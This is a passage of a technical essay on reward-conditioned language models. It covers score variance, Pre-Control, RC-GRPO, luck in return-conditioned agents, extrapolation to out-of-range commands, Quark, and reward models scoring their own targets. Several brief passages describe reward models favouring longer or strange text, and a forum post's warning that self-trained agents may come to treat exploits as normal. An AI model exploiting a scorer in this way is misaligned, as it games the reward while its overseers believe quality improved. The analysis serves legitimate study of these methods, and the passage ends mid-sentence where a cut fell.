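How answer length affects the variation in scores depends on the scorer. If the score behaves like an average over sentences, the scores of longer answers should vary less. If a single mistake ruins the answer, a longer answer has more chances to fail. With a 1% risk of a mistake at every step, a 10-step answer succeeds 90% of the time, a 50-step answer 61% and a 200-step answer 13%. Of these three lengths, scores vary most at 50 steps, where success is least predictable. Some reward models also give longer answers higher scores just for being longer, so variation in length adds variation in score. To check for this, a tester can subtract each prompt's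 average score at a given command from its individual scores at that command, then plot the differences against word count.

### Pre-Control: correcting an answer while the model writes it

Most of the methods so far set a command and leave the model to write. Pre-Control, the method of Zhang and colleagues, steers each answer towards its target during writing. Its stated objective is

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R(y) - \tau)^2\big]$$

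where $\hat R(y)$ is the answer's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is the target. This expected squared error includes scatter as well as the miss of the average, so an even mix of answers that are too high and too low does badly.

A reward model can score only a finished answer, which is too late for steering. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a small network, called a value function, to predict the final score from a partial answer. Its input is the hidden state $h_t$, the list of numbers in the language model's last layer after token $t$:

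$$V(h_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(y) \mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

The training data are one answer per prompt, scored by ArmoRM, a public reward model. At each position, the network learns to match a blend of its own later predictions and the final score $r_T$:

$$G_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{n-1}V(h_{t+n}) + \lambda^{T-t-1}r_T$$

With their setting of $\lambda = 0.9$, at a position three tokens from the end, the next two predictions get weights of 0.1 and 0.09 and the final score gets 0.81. Fifty tokens from the end, the final score has a direct weight below 0.01, and its influence comes mostly through the later predictions.

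During writing, the method repeatedly edits the hidden state:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - \alpha \nabla_{h_t}\big(V(h_t) - \tau\big)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of each edit. Each edit pushes the predicted score toward the target, and editing stops once the prediction is close enough. For several attributes, the method adds up the squared gaps between the predicted scores and their targets.

The edit doesn't quite match the objective, because it corrects the predicted average but not the spread around it. For example, if the target is 0.5, the method would not change a half-written answer that is equally likely to end at 0 or 1, because its predicted score is already 0.5. Later edits can respond as the ending becomes clearer, but fewer words remain to change by then.

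Zhang and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, on 519 prompts from HelpSteer2 and 1,000 programming tasks from Code-UltraFeedback. Each target set a score from 0 to 4 for each of five attributes. An answer succeeds if it matches all five scores exactly, and the success rate covers only prompts whose ordinary answer missed the target. ArmoRM also scored the results. In the table, distance is the total gap between an answer's scores and the target across the five attributes.

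| Model and target | Prompting | Best other method | Pre-Control | Distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2, 4-4-4-2-2 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% | 2.19, 2.16 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2, 3-3-3-2-2 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 2.76, 2.63 |
| Llama, code, all 3 | 6.8% | 13.6% | 17.5% | 2.29, 2.08 |
| Llama, code, all 2 | 6.1% | 16.7% | 30.7% | 2.95, 1.95 |
| Phi, HelpSteer2, 4-4-4-2-2 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 2.46, 2.41 |
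| Phi, HelpSteer2, 3-3-3-2-2 | 5.2% | 8.7% | 9.1% | 2.76, 2.46 |
| Phi, code, all 3 | 9.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% | 1.57, 1.42 |
| Phi, code, all 2 | 2.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% | 3.65, 2.80 |

Pre-Control has the highest success rate in every row, and still misses at least 69% of the time. Matching all five attributes exactly is hard, though. A model that matched each attribute 60% of the time, independently of the others, would match all five only 8% of the time.

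The targets in the table are common combinations in the data. For four other targets, Pre-Control succeeded only 1.8% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% to 1.9% for prompting. For Phi on code, the paper reports 26.2% and 22.3% in one place and 24.1% and 24.8% in another, so differences of a couple of points mean little.

In the first row, 8% of answers changed from misses to exact hits, which should lower the average distance by at least 0.08 if the distances count whole levels. The average fell by only 0.03, so some of the remaining answers must have moved further from the target. This change helps a user who needs an exact match but may not help one who wants to avoid large misses.

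The editing took 0.09 GPU-hours for 434 answers, compared with 0.02 for ordinary writing. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the process by giving the model its previous answer and having it try again, the cumulative number of hits kept growing through three rounds, whereas with prompting it levelled off after two.

### RC-GRPO: making scatter useful in training

Scatter isn't always a fault. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, depends on it. The model makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt's reward $R_j$ becomes an advantage relative to the group:

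$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely. If all attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses reward commands to prevent this. It first fine-tunes a model on multi-turn tasks, such as moving files or managing support tickets with software tools. The training data has equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, each labeled with a high-reward or low-reward token. During reinforcement learning, each of the five attempts in a group gets one of the two tokens at random.

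The law of total variance explains why this should help. If the success rates under the two tokens differ by $d$, and the high token appears with probability $p$, the expected variance within a group of $G$ attempts is at least

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)\,d^2$$

For five attempts and equally frequent tokens, the guaranteed minimum is $0.2d^2$, where $d$ is the difference between the tokens' success rates. This is 0.072 for success rates of 80% and 20% but zero for equal rates, so the argument works only if the model follows its tokens.

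Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 80 held-out tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. An attempt succeeds only if it makes every required tool call and leaves the simulated system in the correct final state.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens during reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | No | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only | Yes | 46.25% | 35.00% |
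| Labelled successes and failures | No | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures | Yes | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on labelled successes and failures. Adding tokens during reinforcement learning then helped Qwen solve nine more tasks and Llama two more, though Llama's gain could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the five commercial models compared, scored 61.25%.

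These figures don't measure tracking, because the final tests used only the high token. The paper gives no success rate for the low token, so a reader can't tell whether the trained model still fails on command. It may not, because the reinforcement learning rewards success whichever token is present. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model counteracts that pressure on low-token attempts.

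The training logs are inconclusive too. The average logged gap between the highest and lowest advantage in a group is 3.58 with tokens and 3.46 without. But five pass-or-fail rewards, normalized as in the formula, can differ by at most 2.5, so the logged figures must cover something other than a single group. Running the same 80 tasks several times under each token would measure the variation directly.

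### When a high reward was luck

Randomness in the environment also makes a reward-conditioned agent's results vary. A past run may have earned a high reward by luck, and an agent that copies its actions may earn less.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling game. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third is also a gamble and never pays exactly 1. If the training data contain all three equally often, a third of the runs that earned 1 come from the second action:

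$$\frac{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1} = \frac13$$

An agent commanded to earn a reward of 1 therefore takes the losing gamble a third of the time. Its average reward is $\tfrac13(-2.5) + \tfrac23(1) \approx -0.17$, and more data would not improve it. In a version of the puzzle game 2048, a Decision Transformer won only about 60% of the time, and its results didn't improve as the training data grew from 5% of the dataset to all five million steps.

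Paster and colleagues prove exactly when an agent that has learned its data perfectly can reliably achieve a goal $z$. At every step, the next state $s_t$ must satisfy

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, \text{outcome} = z)$$

The condition requires that, once the actions are known, the final outcome gives no extra information about what the environment did. A single text answer always meets it, because the environment adds no randomness to text generation and both sides equal 1. With a fixed reward model, copying a high-scoring answer therefore reproduces its score.

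Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows what this is worth for a model trained to imitate successful answers. If its training loss exceeds the lowest possible value by $\Delta$, its success rate differs from that of a perfect imitator by at most

$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$$

The factor $M$ measures how much luck shaped the successful examples, and it equals 1 for text generation. An excess loss of 0.02 over a whole answer guarantees a success rate within 10 percentage points of the ideal, but an excess loss of 2 guarantees nothing. Even without luck, then, ordinary learning errors can still move the success rate far from the ideal.

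Outcomes again depend partly on luck when the model interacts with something outside its own text. Paster and colleagues list conversation among their examples of random tasks, because the other person's reply is unpredictable. Tool use can be random too. Suppose an agent can book a flight through a service that always works or one that fails half the time, and the training data use both equally. A third of the successful runs then used the unreliable service. An agent commanded to succeed will use it equally often and succeed 83% of the time, although it could succeed every time by always choosing the reliable one. The benchmark in *RC-GRPO* probably contains little luck of this kind, since its tools are simulated, but live websites and real users would add more.

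Very high commands make the problem worse. Russo gives an example with 99 volatile options, which average 0.5 but often score near 0 or 1, and one reliable option that averages 0.9. A typical volatile option exceeds 0.9 about 20% of the time, compared with 58% for the reliable one. But it exceeds 0.99 about 6% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the reliable one. Imitating only runs that scored above 0.99 therefore favours the volatile options.

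To correct for luck, Paster and colleagues train on the average reward of a group of similar runs instead of each run's own reward. They choose the groups so that knowing which group a run belongs to reveals as little as possible about its luck. In the game 2048, their agent could follow commands for win rates from about 30% to 80%. A developer could get a similar effect for a tool-using language model by repeating the same plan several times and labelling it with the average result.

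### Keeping the answer nearest the target

For a single text answer, a simple way to reduce scatter is to generate several answers under the same command, score them all and keep the one closest to the target. If each answer hits with probability $h$, at least one of $n$ independent answers hits with probability $1-(1-h)^n$. The table applies this formula to the three prompts from earlier. It uses a target of 1 and a tolerance of half a point, and assumes that scores within each prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 0.32.

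| Prompt | Average score | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee stain | 1.2 | 59% | 97% | over 99% |
| Short poem | 0.4 | 40% | 87% | over 99% |
| Tax | −0.1 | 14% | 46% | 91% |

Selection also corrects some of the error in the average, because it picks answers from the side of the distribution nearer the target. Once $n$ is large, doubling it roughly halves the remaining distance. But the number of answers needed rises steeply for targets far from the prompt's usual scores. If scores are normally distributed, a target two standard deviations from the mean takes about 7 times as many answers to reach the same accuracy as a target at the mean, and a target three standard deviations away takes about 90 times as many.

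Choosing the best of many samples fails if the samples are too alike. For their best-of-128 test, Chang and colleagues raised the temperature from zero to 1 to get more varied rewrites, and excluded very unlikely words to keep the text fluent. Choosing among 128 rewrites worked well but took a lot of computation, and their reinforcement learning did about as well with a single rewrite.

Materzok compared single answers with the best of five and plotted the success rate against the tolerance. Such a curve is more informative than the success rate at one tolerance, because readers can apply their own. Choosing among five answers improved precision for both stories and computer programs. The prompts for programs also included examples of output near the target, and success depended mainly on these examples. Leaving out the requested numbers changed the single-answer success rate only from 66.4%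 to 65.8%, while removing the examples reduced even the best-of-five rate to 0.6% or less.

Revising a near miss can take fewer attempts than starting again. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), three language models missed the requested band of reading difficulty in 68% to 79% of single attempts. The texts that missed were systematically too easy at the two lowest levels and too hard at the other three, so resampling might have repeated the misses. A second test used a loop that measured each text, chose a type of edit and checked the result. The loop reached the requested band 92.5% to 98.8% of the time, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average.

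Selecting among samples reduces scatter only as measured by the scorer used to select. Suppose the scores for one prompt have a variance of 0.32, of which 0.24 reflects real differences in quality and 0.08 is scorer error. Even with enough samples to find an answer that scores exactly 1, that answer's real quality still varies with a standard deviation of about 0.24. For the tax question, its real quality averages only 0.73, because a score so far above the prompt's usual one is probably due in part to error. Drawing more samples can't reduce this variation or shortfall, and the selecting scorer's own scores can't reveal them.

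## What happens when the command exceeds anything seen in training?

The training data contain no answer with the commanded score, so they don't determine how the model should respond. In published tests, as commands rose past the training range, achieved rewards kept rising, levelled off or collapsed, depending on the model and its data. Most of those tests used game-playing and robot-control agents. The best-known language-model example, conditional alignment, gave good answers under a command of 5.0, but its paper doesn't report the rewards those answers achieved.

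### Commands without examples

The ideal model described earlier would reproduce the distribution of training answers that have the commanded score. If no answer has that score, there is no distribution to reproduce. The training loss doesn't determine the response either, because it has no term for labels that never occur. Two models with the same training loss can therefore respond to a command of 5.0 in opposite ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about control agents, noting that a target far above the data requires extrapolation and that the training objective doesn't constrain the result.

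When the commanded reward exceeds anything seen in training, the model's behavior depends on how its network handles unfamiliar numbers. A control agent usually takes the target as a numerical input, so an unusually large target can push the network's internal values beyond their range in training. A language model reads the score as text, and the training method doesn't determine which of its learned associations will guide its response to an unfamiliar score such as 5. It may have learned from ordinary text that 5 is more than 2, and from its labels that larger numbers go with better answers. But most of the 5s in its labels came after a decimal point, as in 0.5 and 1.5, where they have little to do with quality.

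High labels also become scarce well before the range ends. In the earlier example of 100,000 normally distributed scores, only about three would lie above 4.0, and there is a 97% chance that none would lie above 5.0. A command of 4.0 may be within the range, but a model can't learn much from three examples.

### What the tracking curve can look like

Suppose the invented model from the earlier example, with its slope of 0.4, was trained on scores up to 2.5. The table shows four ways its curve might continue for commands above 2.5.

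| Outcome | Command 2 | Command 3 | Command 4 | Command 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued rise | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Plateau | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Return to ordinary answers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Broken text | 0.9 | 0.6 | −1.5 | −3.0 |

Even if the average reward keeps rising, it falls 2.9 points short of a command of 5. If it plateaus, it falls further short, but this doesn't harm a user who just wants the best answer available. In the third row, the model gradually stops responding to the number and writes as if it had no command, so its average reward falls back to what it would be without one. Broken text usually scores badly, but a reward model can also give strange text a high score, so the relevance check described earlier is essential here.

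The tester needs histograms here as well, because the average may stay level if half of the answers improve and half get much worse. The tester should fit the slope only to commands inside the training range. Adding the plateau's three extra points to the original five would lower the slope from 0.4 to 0.27, although the model's behaviour inside the range hasn't changed.

### Conditional alignment at a command of 5.0

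Hu and colleagues called their 2023 version of the recipe conditional alignment. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on instructions. They scored about 100,000 answers with a reward model of the same size, trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. Most of the normalized scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but Hu and colleagues commanded 5.0 for evaluation. They call 5.0 "a better choice" in a footnote, which gives no results for 2.5 or any other command.

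The test used 160 prompts on subjects from mathematics to role-play. For each prompt, GPT-4 received five models' answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness.

| Training method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Only answers that scored above average | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 |
| All answers, weighted by score | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 |
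| Conditional alignment, command 5.0 | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 |

Conditional alignment clearly beat plain fine-tuning and roughly tied with PPO, while using 65 GPU-hours to PPO's 730. The methods in the second and third rows used the same scored answers and did worse than plain fine-tuning, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. Putting the score in the input seems to have helped. Human raters also ranked conditional alignment level with PPO, but they judged richness, clarity and friendliness and did not check whether the answers were true.

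None of this shows that the answers achieved a reward of 5.0. GPT-4's ratings are on a different scale, and Hu and colleagues don't report the reward model's scores for the answers. A model whose achieved reward levelled off at 1.5 would also beat one whose answers averaged 0. Hu and colleagues already had the reward model, so they could easily have scored the 160 answers with it.

The paper shows responses to one prompt, a question about how to improve time management, under three commands. Under 5.0, the model produced a sensible numbered list that began with setting goals and making a schedule. Under 0.0, it responded, "What kinds of things do you need to do?" Under −5.0, it produced "Write a code in python to find to find to compute differential equation".

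The last reply is garbled and off-topic, but it may still follow the command, because a terrible answer should get a terrible score. When the commanded reward is very low, neither the text nor a very low score lets a tester tell obedience from breakdown, though the two look different when the commanded reward is very high. One example can't establish a trend in either direction, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with inputs unlike the training data.

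### Decimals or levels

Yang and colleagues, whose plot of commanded against achieved reward came up earlier, thought their model might be able to extrapolate to larger rewards. They also suggested that SteerLM's small set of whole-number levels might limit its ability to do so. They made this suggestion while comparing their model with related work and offered no experiment to support it.

A scale from 0 to 9 has no defined value above 9, whereas decimals leave room for a larger number. But a model that reads numbers as text can read "12" as easily as "5.0", and it won't necessarily interpret a command well just because the command can be written. *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement* (2023) warns that models may struggle with unseen values whether their control codes are discrete or continuous, and uses repeated revision of a text instead.

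Yang and colleagues kept their own commands within a moderate range. They drew 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and used the largest and smallest, usually around 4 and −4, as the ends of the command range. This kept a few outliers in the dataset from setting the maximum, but it also means that the highest command doesn't depend on the highest label. If a reward model's scores stop at 2.5, a user who commands a 4 will be extrapolating without knowing it.

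*Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) controls text by changing the model instead of the prompt. It blends the parameters of two models fine-tuned to opposite ends of an attribute, with a setting of 0 for one model and 1 for the other. The attribute changes smoothly between these settings, and control stays stable a little way outside them, to about −1 and 2. Beyond that, the attribute score changes unpredictably. Perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, starts to rise sharply near the same limits. So text models can extrapolate to some extent before control fails, at least when they don't have to interpret a number.

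### What happened with control agents

In 2021, Chen and colleagues gave their Decision Transformer targets above the best result in its training data for the submarine game Seaquest, and concluded that it was "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But the agent had a lot of room to improve, since it scored 2.5 on Seaquest in the main tests, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. Exceeding the training data is easier when that data is weak than when it consists of answers already near the best anyone can write.

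A year later, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) reported much less reassuring results in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler agent that feeds the current state and the target into a small network. They trained both to control a simulated two-legged walker from three datasets. With the two better datasets, RvS's achieved reward held up when the target exceeded the training range. With the worst, in which most runs earned little, its reward peaked near that of the best run in the data and then dropped steeply as the target rose. The Decision Transformer's reward stayed level on all three datasets.

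Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer was safe because it could ignore the target. Its target is a separate token, and attention can give an unfamiliar token little weight, whereas RvS mixes the target into every decision. To test this, they merged the target and the state into a single token, so that the network could no longer ignore the target. The altered Decision Transformer followed its target closely within the training range, but its performance deteriorated quickly outside it.

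This is a problem for accurate tracking because the same weak attention to the target can flatten the curve inside the training range. A plateau above the range is more reassuring if the curve within the range is steep. A reward-conditioned language model also reads its score as separate tokens, so by this argument it might level off at 5.0. The garbled reply under −5.0 hints that extreme commands can still affect its output.

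The remedy in the same paper makes the plateau deliberate. During training it shows the best runs more often and adds a penalty for runs above the 95th percentile of reward:

$$\mathcal{C}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[r_\tau > \hat r_{95}]\;\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \big(a_t - \pi_\theta(s_t, \omega_t^{\varepsilon})\big)^2\right]$$

Here $r_\tau$ is the run's total reward, $a_t$ is the action it took in state $s_t$, and $\omega_t^{\varepsilon}$ is its target plus enough random noise to raise the initial target to at least the dataset's maximum. The agent thus learns to respond to an impossible target as it would to a very high one. Together the two changes improved RvS by 18% and the Decision Transformer by 8% on a set of movement tasks. A developer could similarly inflate the labels of some of the best answers in a text dataset. A command of 5.0 would then safely produce a very good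 answer, though the answer still wouldn't score 5.0.

An agent can appear to follow an out-of-range command without extrapolating. In a maze test, *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* commanded RvS to earn more than any training run from the starting point had earned. RvS succeeded on one dataset because it fell back on its usual behaviour, which happened to lead to a place from which the data showed the way to the goal. It failed once the data also contained runs that set off in another direction.

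*Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) studied a controller for a four-legged robot. A target outside the training range raised the average reward above that of the uncommanded controller, almost to the level of a controller with a properly scaled target. But the average was misleading, because many more runs terminated early when the large target caused overly large corrections.

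Recent theory offers little support for commands beyond the data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) explains that the standard guarantees require a target that has some probability of occurring in the data. In its toy example, the total rewards are 75, 80 and 81, so only those three numbers are valid commands, and the standard method can do no better than the best run. An agent might do better by combining the good parts of different runs, but the guarantees don't cover this.

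### Quark: raising the top level by resampling

Quark avoids the problem by never commanding a level without examples. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) repeat a cycle of writing, scoring, sorting and training:

1. The starting model writes an answer to every training prompt, and a scorer rates each answer. The results form a pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and divides it into equal groups, usually five. Each group gets its own token.
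3. The model trains on answers from all groups, with the group's token in the input.
4. The model answers every prompt again under the top token. The scorer rates the new answers, the program adds them to the pool, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The training objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\right]$$

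where $r_k$ is the token of group $k$, $p_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from it. Each group supplies an equal share of the training examples, so the top level is never scarce.

The improvement comes from variation within the top group. Some answers under the top token score higher than others, and only the better ones keep that token after the next sort. Russo describes imitating successes this way as a conservative form of improvement, which tends to fail by changing too little.

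To see how far the levels can move in an idealized case, suppose the first answers have standard normal scores, each cycle adds one answer per prompt, and the model reproduces its top group perfectly with no penalty for drift.

| Average score of the group | First sort | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 1.40 | 1.94 | 2.29 | 2.54 |
| Bottom fifth | −1.40 | −0.97 | −0.64 | −0.35 |

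The top fifth keeps the same token while its average score rises by more than a point. An answer that scores 1.40 is typical of the top fifth after the first sort but falls in the second-lowest fifth after the fourth. Scores in the bottom fifth rise too, because the pool fills up with better answers. Since the scores a token stands for change, anyone who wants to use the tokens as a scale has to publish the cut-offs and remeasure the tracking curve after every cycle.

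Lu and colleagues observed the same shift when they used Quark to make GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, less toxic. Toxicity fell from cycle to cycle under all five tokens, and within each cycle, higher-reward tokens produced less toxic text. The share of test prompts that produced at least one toxic text in 25 continuations fell from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO. The Perspective API scored the text both in training and for these results, but human raters also found Quark's text less toxic.

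Resampling at the top token greatly reduced toxicity. In a validation test, toxicity was 3.5% with the full method and 18.3% when new answers came from the starting model instead. Training on the top group alone reduced it further, to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. Finer groups also lowered toxicity, because the top ninth of a pool is less toxic than the top fifth, but they made the text slightly less fluent.

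### Commanding a percentile

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post, proposes a similar idea for agents that learn first from human examples and then from their own attempts. It suggests commanding a percentile of the rewards seen so far, such as the 95th, and recalculating that percentile as the rewards rise. The post compares this with a quantilizer, an agent that chooses from the better portion of ordinary behaviour instead of searching for the best possible behaviour.

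For the conditional recipe, the 95th percentile of the scores is 1.64 if they follow a standard normal distribution. About 1,100 of 100,000 answers would have the label 1.6, so the model would have plenty of examples for that command. A single scoring error would also barely change the percentile, whereas one answer mistakenly scored 9.0 would raise the highest score seen to 9.0.

The command moves over time, much like Quark's top token. The post contrasts this with a fixed target, which does not change as the agent improves and makes the agent more like a satisficer, one that accepts a good enough result. A user who wants a particular score needs the fixed target. A moving percentile suits a developer who wants gradual improvement, but many small steps can still lead far from the original data. The post warns that an agent trained on its own attempts for long enough could come to treat exploits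 as normal. One safeguard it mentions is keeping a fixed share of human examples, perhaps half, in the training data. The post presents all this as a proposal to test.

### A clean test

To test whether a language model can extrapolate, a developer can withhold the highest-scoring answers from training and then command scores in that range. The developer scores the whole dataset, normalizes the scores, and removes the top tenth. If the scores are normally distributed, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The developer then trains one model on the remaining answers and another on the full dataset. They should also train a third on a random nine tenths of the dataset to measure the effect of having less data.

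Both the labels and the commands must keep the original normalization. Recalculating the mean and standard deviation after the cut would turn an old score of 1.28 into 1.75. A command of 1.7 would then fall inside the training range but be wrongly counted as extrapolation. The developer must also remove the withheld answers from any earlier fine-tuning data. In Hu and colleagues' setup, for example, part of the scored data came from the instruction-tuning set.

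All three models then answer the same new prompts under commands from inside and outside the reduced range, such as 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The model trained on everything shows what is achievable. If it can't raise its average between 1.2 and 2.0 either, the prompts or the model's ability may be the obstacle. If it can, a simple ratio measures how much of the rise survives without examples:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{cut}}(2.0) - m_{\text{cut}}(1.2)}{m_{\text{full}}(2.0) - m_{\text{full}}(1.2)}$$

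Here $m$ is the average achieved reward at the command in brackets. An $E$ of 1 means the model extrapolates as well as if it had been trained on the scores, 0 means a plateau, and a negative value means a reversal. If the full model's average reward rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and the reduced model's rises from 0.6 to 0.7, $E$ is 0.25. Distinguishing a rise of 0.1 from a plateau would take about 500 prompts, according to the sample-size formula given earlier and assuming the same variation between answers.

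Random variation will push some answers above 1.28 even under a command of 1.2, so the test is whether the share of such answers grows under a command of 2.0. A command of 5.0 is worth adding for all three models, because it exceeds the rewards in even the full dataset and would show whether Hu and colleagues' choice was sensible.

*An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control* (2021) used a similar design before there were reward-conditioned chat models. It withheld ranges of text length, amount of editing and sentiment from training, then commanded the missing values. In one length test it trained on texts of up to 20 words or word fragments and commanded longer ones, and in another it withheld the short texts. It compared five ways of giving the model the control value and reported results for seen and unseen ranges separately. Repeating the reward test with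 decimals and with whole-number levels would test Yang and colleagues' suggestion in the same way. The levels should be ordinary numerals, because a special token left out of training would have no learned meaning.

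## Can the reward model judge the targets it set?

A reward model's scores show whether an answer earned the commanded score, but not whether the answer is as good as that score suggests. In many of the tests described so far, a single reward model labelled the training answers, defined what each commanded score meant, and scored the results. If that reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model learns from its labels to write that kind of answer under high commands, and the final scoring counts those answers as successes.

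### What self-scoring can establish

If a reward model scored answers only by length, a language model trained on its labels could still track them perfectly, with a slope of 1 and no error. A command of 2 would produce answers two standard deviations longer than average, and a reader could not tell from the tracking curve that quality had played no part.

Self-scoring is still the right first test. The command is a number on this reward model's scale, so no other scorer can check it directly. If the language model misses the commanded score on this scale, the cause is either what it learned or a prompt that doesn't allow that score. Self-scoring is also enough for some purposes, such as when a developer's answers must pass a filter built on the same reward model.

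Another scorer's scale has its own zero and unit. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate the same 88,000 answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed a concept, such as humour. The average ratings were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1. If the target had been 60, the average would have been within a point of it by the first judge's ratings and about 20 points short by the third's. A miss that appears only in a second judge's ratings may therefore be just a difference in scale.

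Researchers sometimes use circular scoring on purpose. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both write the grading criteria for training and judge the trained model's answers. They argue that using the same model for both rules out disagreement between judges as an explanation, so the results show only the effect of better criteria. In their health tests, refining the criteria raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1, from 21.7% to 34.4%. The score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, rose from 0.30 to 0.35. The win rate alone couldn't have shown that the answers improved by any standard other than GPT-4.1's.

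### A 2 on one prompt and a 2 on another

Self-scoring also can't reveal the arbitrary zero described earlier. A reward model trained on comparisons can add any function $f(x)$ of the prompt to its scores, because $f(x)$ cancels in the pairwise loss:

$$\big(r(x,y_w) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* that an answer scoring 4 on one prompt need not be better than one scoring 2 on another.

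Normalizing the labels doesn't remove the reward model's per-prompt offsets, because it shifts every prompt's scores by the same amount. Suppose the scores of ordinary answers to any prompt have a standard deviation of 0.7, but the offsets centre them on 0.7 for the coffee-stain question and −0.7 for the tax question. About one in eight ordinary answers to the stain question would then reach 1.5, compared with about one in 1,200 for the tax question. A command of 1.5 therefore requires a fairly good answer to the stain question and an extraordinary answer to the tax question. The language model can learn these offsets from the labels, and the reward model applies them again when it scores the results, so self-scoring would show both targets being met equally well.

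Quantile calibration removes the offset by replacing each score with a rank among answers to the same prompt. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, define the calibrated reward as the chance that an answer $y$ outscores an answer $z$ that a fixed reference model writes to the same prompt, with ties counting half:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

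Adding $f(x)$ raises both scores equally, so $C$ stays the same, as it does under any other change that preserves the order of the scores, such as doubling them all. If ties are negligible, the $C$ values of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. A developer can estimate $C$ by sampling reference answers and calculating the fraction that score lower. With 100 samples, the standard error for an answer at the 90th percentile is 0.03.

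A command of 0.9 would then always mean an answer that beats 90% of what the reference model would write. The rebuilt version of Quark applies the same principle by ranking each post's summaries against one another. But if the reference model knows little about tax, an answer at its 90th percentile may still be wrong. Everything from a very good answer to the best possible one is also squeezed between 0.99 and 1, and the ranks keep every mistake in the reward model's ordering. Balashankar and colleagues designed the method for training models to earn higher rewards, so their results don't show how well a language model follows commanded quantiles.

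Training a reward model on ratings sets the zero point of its scores more directly. If the model predicts human ratings without bias, adding an offset $f$ to its scores for one prompt raises its average squared error on that prompt by $f^2$, so training removes the offset. The scores are then comparable across prompts to the extent that people rate consistently. In *HelpSteer2*, agreement between raters on helpfulness was at first only 0.465, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.791 with clearer guidelines, extra raters and heavy filtering, discarding about half of all annotations. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.428.

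Some newer judges combine the two kinds of training. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives each of two answers an absolute helpfulness score and ranks them. Its training rewards the correct ranking and penalizes each score for its distance from a target value.

### Noisy labels flatten the curve

Even with a common zero, a label measures quality imperfectly. Write the label as $L = q + e$, where $q$ is quality and $e$ is an independent error that averages 0. If both follow normal curves, the expected quality of answers with label $c$ is

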